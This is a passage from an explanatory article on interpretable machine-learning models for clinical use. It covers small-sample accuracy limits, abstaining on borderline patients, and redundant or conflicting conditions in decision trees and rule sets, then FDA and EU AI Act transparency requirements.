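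Only one of those five datasets, on heart disease, was medical. Fernandes and Rocha also used heart disease data, and their logistic regression classified 85.6% of 90 test patients correctly. The 95% interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so a test this small could easily miss a black box's advantage of three or four percentage points. A hospital would need a much larger comparison on its own records, and should check the predicted probabilities as well as the labels.

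A readable model can also leave borderline patients unclassified. When Fernandes and Rocha allowed this, the heart disease model left 42% of patients unclassified and classified 96% of the rest correctly. The remaining patients were easier to classify, and the model itself had not improved. Still, sending uncertain cases to a clinician may be safer than giving a confident explanation for a weak prediction.

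### Redundant and conflicting rules in readable models

A readable model can still have rules that make poor explanations. In Kanamori's demonstration, one man satisfies two rules, with weights of 1.255 and 0.906, and the model predicts a low income because their sum is above −1.637. If he satisfied no rules, his sum would be zero and the prediction would be the same. The two rules added to his score, but the label depended more on the rules he didn't satisfy, such as those for large capital gains or being married.

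Decision trees have a different problem because their paths can include redundant conditions. Suppose a tree for the ward model tests lactate, then age, then breathing. For a flagged 50-year-old, the path reads "raised lactate and under 65 and fast breathing, therefore high risk". "Under 65" is redundant because the tree also flags older patients with the same signs, but a clinician could easily conclude that being younger raised the risk. Siala and colleagues found redundant conditions in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular software package, and the other 21 appear to be those where the check did not finish in time. On average, about a third of the conditions in the affected trees were redundant. In trees from a tool that searches for the best possible tree, the share was 10%.

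Rules in the same set can also contradict one another. Siala and colleagues found that, for the Orange package, both rules could apply to the same case in half of all pairs with different predictions. For Boomer, which combines the votes of many rules by design, the figure was 99%. The prediction then depends on how the software resolves the conflict, so a clinician who reads one rule can't be sure of the result. Siala and colleagues also prove that, for rules that fix exact values, a rule with no redundant conditions is a minimal guarantee of its prediction if the set has no such conflicts.

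These findings weaken the claim that readable models need no further explanation, but not the case for using such models. When the model is itself a set of rules, a team can use a solver to find conflicts and redundant conditions, and remove the redundant conditions without changing what the rules cover. With a black box, the team would first have to establish whether the rules described the model at all.

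### What regulators require

Neither US nor EU law requires a local rule, and a rule alone would probably not satisfy either. In the United States, decision-support software for clinicians can stay outside medical-device regulation only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's non-binding guidance on such software, revised in January 2026 and already in use, recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation, most of which a local rule doesn't provide. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and will require human overseers to be able to interpret it correctly. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that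 the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some listed uses, the Act also gives people affected by a decision a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, so a hospital could include a local rule in its explanation, but "65 or over and diabetes" would not help anyone interpret the ward model correctly.
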